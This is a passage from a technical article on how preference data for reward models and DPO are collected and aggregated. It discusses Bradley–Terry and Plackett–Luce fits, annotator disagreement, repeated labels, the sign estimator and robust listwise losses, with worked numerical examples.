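where $C$ is a constant, $p$ is the true share of annotators who prefer $y$, and $f$ is how often the data compare the two responses. The fit is the closest Bradley–Terry model, with the most weight on the pairs that the developer compares most often.

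The choice of pairs to compare can change the fitted worths. Suppose three equal groups rank the responses A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in two-thirds of comparisons. If the developer collects all three pairs equally often, the fitted worths are equal. If the data contain no comparisons of A and C, the fitted worths are 4, 2 and 1, and the model predicts that A beats C 80% of the time, although A actually wins only a third of the time. A complete ranking avoids this problem because it includes every pair in its list once.

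A good fit also does not prove that the reward measures quality. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly if the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt come independently from two separate sources. The learned reward is then the log ratio of the two sources' probabilities, as it was for best-of-N data. A developer could arrange this by pairing a strong model's answers with a weak model's, but the reward would then measure resemblance to the strong model. Experiments by He and colleagues showed that DPO can perform badly when a response's source always predicts its label.

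### What repeated questions reveal

A 50–50 split among annotators has at least three possible causes. They may be guessing, they may belong to two groups with firm and opposite views, or they may see a tie that the interface does not let them report. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous forced choices cannot distinguish these causes, however many annotators a developer hires, because each new annotator's choice is another draw from the same 50–50 distribution.

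Asking the same annotator twice does help. Code each answer as +1 or −1, and let $\tau$ be the variance between annotators in their average answers. Saravanan and colleagues show that

$$D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2},$$

where $D_{\text{different}}$ is the chance that two annotators disagree, and $D_{\text{same}}$ is the chance that one annotator gives different answers on two occasions. Letting annotators report ties reveals the third cause. The table applies this to A and C.

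| Annotators | Two annotators disagree | One annotator disagrees with themselves | Ties, if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All guess | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two groups with firm views | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Two groups, with odds of 4 to 1 and 1 to 4 | 50% | 32% | 0% |
| All see a tie and pick at random | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Diagnosing one comparison this way takes many labels. Saravanan and colleagues' guarantee requires about 15,000 repeated pairs of labels and 61,000 single labels to classify a comparison with 95% confidence when $\tau$ and the share of ties are each at least 0.1 from their decision thresholds. These bounds are conservative, and in their simulations a few dozen repeated pairs and 512 single labels per comparison worked well. A developer who only wants to know how much of the disagreement is persistent can average the gap over many comparisons, using three labels for each, two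 from one annotator and one from another.

The method assumes that the two answers are independent given the annotator's views. People who remember their first answer and repeat it will appear to have firm views even if they were guessing. Repeats therefore need to be separated in time, preferably with the responses shown in a different order.

A ranking of three or more responses contains some of the same evidence, because one person makes all the choices in it. In the two-group example, only the orders A, B, C and C, B, A ever appear, whereas guessing would produce all six. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes to Qin and colleagues the general result that identifying hidden types of annotator requires rankings of at least three responses, not just pairs. If every prompt has only one ranking, though, finding the groups also requires a model that connects preferences across prompts.

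### Recovering the average reward

A developer may accept disagreement and aim for the response with the highest average reward. Suppose 70% of users give a short answer a reward 1 higher than a long one, and 30% give it a reward 5 lower. The short answer's average reward is then 0.8 lower. But it wins 73% of comparisons in the first group and almost none in the second, which comes to 51% overall, so a Bradley–Terry fit gives it the higher reward. It would still win 51% if the second group's reward gap were a hundred times as large.

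Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) explain this bias in *The Sign Estimator*. If the feature differences between responses are normally distributed, the Bradley–Terry fit points in the direction of a weighted average of users' preferences. Each user's weight is the average of $p(1-p)$, the variance of their choices. In the comparison above, this is 0.197 for a user in the majority and 0.007 for one in the minority, so users with the strongest preferences get the least weight.

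Their remedy, which ICML published in 2026, replaces the usual loss with

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[(2Y-1)\,\operatorname{sign}\big(r(y_1)-r(y_2)\big)\Big],$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the user prefers $y_1$ and 0 otherwise. This rewards the model only for predicting the majority's choice on each pair, whatever the size of the majority. If users' rewards are spread symmetrically around the average, the majority always prefers the response with the higher average reward, so the estimator recovers the right order. It does not recover the size of the gaps. The angle between the estimated and true weights also shrinks slowly, in proportion to $n^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as many labels.

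Symmetry is essential here. In the example of short and long answers, the majority prefers the response with the lower average, so the sign estimator makes the same mistake as the Bradley–Terry fit. Aouad and colleagues motivate their method with a similar 70–30 population, but the method does not solve that case.

The sign estimator helped even though their experiment did not guarantee symmetry. They simulated 200 people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions, and used GPT-4o-mini to estimate each one's preferences on 43,834 pairs of responses. With 200,000 labels, the angle between the estimated and true average preferences was 41° for the sign estimator and 63° for the Bradley–Terry fit. The sign estimator ordered about 8% of pairs wrongly, compared with about 12% for Bradley–Terry. It also beat a method that sorted users into two, three or five groups by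 their past choices. These preferences came from one language model imitating 200 people, so real disagreement could be larger or less symmetric.

Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, do without symmetry by asking each user the same question several times. Their aim is to rank language models by average usefulness over users and tasks, as a platform such as LM Arena might, from users' comparisons of two models' answers. For a given user and task, let $p$ be the probability of preferring the first model. The user's reward gap is then the log odds, which has the expansion

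$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{p^k - (1-p)^k}{k}.$$

The term $p^k$ is the probability that the user picks the first model $k$ times in a row. Asking each user $d$ times therefore gives unbiased estimates of the first $d$ terms, and a developer can average these estimates over users. The error from the missing terms shrinks exponentially with $d$.

For the short and long answers, the expected estimates with one to five questions per user are 0.027, 0.041, 0.030, 0.006 and −0.023. All but the last wrongly favour the short answer. A second question never changes the sign, because $p^2 - (1-p)^2$ equals $p - (1-p)$.

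Aiyer and Shao prove that a number of questions per user proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ is both necessary and sufficient, where ε is the smallest gap in average usefulness between two models. With fewer questions, two populations with opposite rankings can produce identical data. Estimating each user's reward gap by maximum likelihood within its allowed range, and then averaging, needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ questions per user. Cutting off estimates at the edge of the range biases them, and adding users does not remove the bias.

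The average number of questions can be much smaller than the maximum. In one version of the method, a random draw decides how many times to ask each user, and the rare later terms get extra weight to compensate. In simulations with five models, this version needed between 1 and 2.24 questions per user on average. Some of the simulated users had preferences based on votes from LM Arena. With real people, memory would again be a problem.

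Different annotators can replace these repeats if the same panel labels every pair and represents all users in the right proportions. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives a loss that uses only the pairs on which the whole panel agrees. Among these pairs, the odds that the panel prefers one response to the other are the product of the members' individual odds, so the log-odds are the sum of the members' reward gaps. The loss is smallest when the model's gap equals this sum divided by the panel's size, which is the average gap. When views differ strongly, the loss discards most pairs. A panel of seven majority users and three minority users would agree about the short and long answers roughly once in 10,000 comparisons.

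### Turning several labels into one

Most projects collect several labels to improve quality, then reduce them to one. For example, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a dataset of 40,476 human-labelled pairs, by having three to five people rate each pair on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). They kept the three ratings that agreed most and discarded the pair if these differed by more than 2. Otherwise, they averaged the three and rounded the result. They kept tied pairs in the dataset but did not train their reward models on them.

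This procedure removes careless ratings, but it can also remove the ratings of a substantial minority. If five people give ratings of −3, −3, 2, 2 and 3, the last three agree most, and the pair enters the dataset as a clear win for the second response. The final label doesn't show that two of the five strongly preferred the first. Wang and colleagues report high agreement between annotators, with a weighted kappa of 0.89 where 1 is perfect, partly because they calculated it after this filtering.

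Combining labels also changes the preference odds that a reward model learns, even when all annotators follow the same Bradley–Terry model. The table assumes three labels per pair.

| Use of the three labels | A over B | A over C |
|---|---|---|
| Train on each label separately | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Train on the majority vote | 2.9 | 8.6 |
| Keep only unanimous pairs | 8.0 | 64.0 |

Training on every label separately preserves the true odds and requires no extra annotation. Majority voting exaggerates the gap between responses, and keeping only the pairs on which three annotators agree triples the log-odds, so the panel method has to divide them by the number of members. A developer who wants cleaner labels for DPO may accept this distortion, but it makes the effective β smaller than the chosen one.

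The way developers handle ties also affects the estimated odds. Suppose 48% of annotators prefer A, 12% prefer C and 40% see no difference. If the developer drops the ties, the odds in favour of A are 4 to 1. If the interface forces a choice and the annotators who see no difference pick at random, the odds are about 2.1 to 1.

Whether to concentrate labels on some items also depends on how quickly extra labels lose value. Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, measured this by predicting one person's label from the others' in three collections of dialogue, where three people had labelled the emotion in each utterance. Seeing one other label reduced the prediction loss by 0.583, 0.578 and 0.180 on the three collections, and seeing a second reduced it by a further 0.221, 0.184 and 0.069. The second label reduced the loss by only 32% to 38% as much as the first,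 which favours spreading labels over more items.

Wen and colleagues also tested policies that give extra labels to the items predicted to benefit most. These policies beat dividing the labels equally on two collections but not on the third, where the available features did not predict which items needed more labels. This evidence applies only indirectly to preference data, because the labels recorded emotions rather than comparisons, and the aim was to predict opinions about one item, whereas a reward model can combine evidence from many.

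### Near-ties, careless ranks and fatigue

The Plackett–Luce model already allows for some noise within a single ranking. It assumes that annotators order two nearly equal responses almost at random, so errors on near-ties average out over enough rankings, but errors from carelessness that depends on the position in the ranking do not.

Suppose annotators choose the best of A, B and C with the usual probabilities but order the other two by tossing a coin. The table shows what odds a model would learn from these rankings under each loss.

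| Loss | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True odds | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Top choice only | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| All pairs | 1.82 | 1.35 | 2.46 |
| Full ranking | 1.80 | 1.23 | 2.20 |

Both losses that use the whole order shrink the gaps between responses, especially the weaker ones. The full-ranking loss does slightly worse because it gives the last choice more weight. Collecting more rankings would not correct this for either loss. If annotators are careful only about the best response, the developer should train only on their choice of best response, even though a careful complete ranking of three would carry 75% more information than that choice. This is consistent with Tang and Feng's suggestion that the lower ranks added noise to their data.

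Fatigue would make such errors more common as lists grow. Katkuri and colleagues mention fatigue and subtle differences between candidates as reasons researchers have preferred to ask people to compare pairs. But no person ranked the lists in their experiments, so the results do not measure fatigue.

In a simple model of fatigue, annotators return a completely random order with probability $q$, which multiplies the information in a ranking of nearly equal responses by $(1-q)^2$. Without fatigue, a list of nine is worth 12.3 random comparisons and a list of five is worth 5.4. The longer list therefore loses its advantage if annotators rank it at random about a third of the time and rank the shorter one carefully. A developer can check for fatigue by giving some annotators the same lists again and seeing whether their consistency falls with list length.

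### A full-ranking loss that allows for errors

Some rankings in a dataset will be wrong, and the developer seldom knows which. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, change the full-ranking loss to allow for this. They suppose that up to a share ρ of the probability on the observed order $\tau^*$ might belong to other orders, and they train against the worst case:

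$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = (1-\rho)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{full}}(\tau^*) + \rho\,\max_{\tau}\mathcal{L}_{\text{full}}(\tau).$$

The worst order ranks the responses from lowest reward to highest, so finding it only requires sorting. The loss of an order is the sum, over successive choices, of the logarithm of the total worth of the responses still available, minus the sum of all the rewards. The second sum is the same in every order, and the first is largest when the responses with the highest rewards are chosen last.

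Suppose a model gives responses A, B and C worths of 4, 2 and 1, and the observed order is A, B, C. The ordinary loss is 0.965 for this order and 3.045 for the reverse order. With ρ = 0.05, the robust loss is 1.069. The extra term always pulls the rewards closer together, and does so more strongly as the model becomes more confident.

The effect is easiest to calculate for pairs. If the better response wins with probability $p$, the robust loss is smallest when the model predicts $p(1-\rho)$, or ½ if that is larger. With ρ = 0.05, true odds of 4 to 1 become 3.2 to 1, and if the better response wins less than 52.6% of the time, the model predicts a tie. Random label errors already shrink the reward gaps between responses, and this loss shrinks them further, so it does not recover the true rewards from corrupted data. It probably helps by stopping a large model from fitting each wrong label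 too closely.

Wu and colleagues tested it on UltraFeedback's lists of four responses. They corrupted a share of the training rankings, either by swapping the two neighbours with the closest scores or by moving a lower response to the top. The table shows Kendall's tau against clean rankings of new lists, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The robust columns use ρ = 0.05.

| Training rankings | DPO, 0.6B model | Full ranking, 0.6B | Robust, 0.6B | DPO, 8B model | Full ranking, 8B | Robust, 8B |
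|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.298 | 0.288 | 0.276 | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 |
| 40% with a near-tie swapped | 0.266 | 0.268 | 0.274 | 0.291 | 0.348 | 0.356 |
| All with a near-tie swapped | 0.261 | 0.244 | 0.262 | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 |
| 40% with a wrong top response | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.251 | 0.302 | 0.321 | 0.329 |
| All with a wrong top response | 0.036 | 0.119 | 0.154 | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 |

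The robust loss does better than the ordinary full-ranking loss in every corrupted row and slightly worse on clean data. Its gains are large only in the last row, where every top response is wrong, which is an extreme case. The other gains, between 0.005 and 0.018, are about the same size as the shortfalls on clean data. The results also depend on ρ. With ρ = 0.10, the robust loss did worse than the ordinary one in seven of the eight corrupted rows. Neither kind of corruption resembles the errors annotators make when they rank the middle responses carelessly or get tired.

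In a second experiment, the language model generated new lists during training and a reward model ranked them. The trained model was scored by how often GPT-4 preferred its answer to the dataset's preferred one. Without the robust term, moving from pairs to lists of four slightly lowered this rate, from 7.8% to 5.9% on the smaller model and from 25.0% to 23.8% on the larger. With the best setting of ρ for each model, lists of four reached 10.5% and 28.9%, while pairs with the same settings reached 10.2% and 27.7%. Wu and colleagues conclude that the robust term makes longer lists more reliable. The results support this, because pairs improved only about half as much as lists, but lists of four finished only 0.3 and 1.2 points ahead of pairs.

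### Near-certain preferences

Strong agreement is also a problem, because it makes the Bradley–Terry model's predictions sensitive to small changes in win rates. Suppose A and C each beat B 99% of the time. The model then implies that A and C are equally good, so each would beat the other 50% of the time. If A's rate against B is really 99.9%, its odds are about ten times as high, and the model implies that A beats C 91% of the time, a rise of 41 points. If A and C each beat B 60% of the time instead, raising A's rate to 60.9% would raise its predicted rate against C by only 0.9 points.

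According to Katkuri and colleagues, Xu and Kankanhalli find this fragility in both the Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce models when preferences are nearly certain, and prove that Plackett–Luce rankings are strictly less sensitive to it. Ranking the three responses together also helps in practice, because the annotator compares A with C directly and the estimate need not depend on how rarely B wins.

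Distinguishing a 99% win rate from a 99.9% one takes a great many labels, because the less preferred response wins ten comparisons in a thousand at 99% and one at 99.9%. Filtering for agreement pushes ordinary preferences towards this range, where win rates are hard to tell apart. With three annotators, keeping only unanimous pairs turns A's 80% win rate over C into 98.5%.
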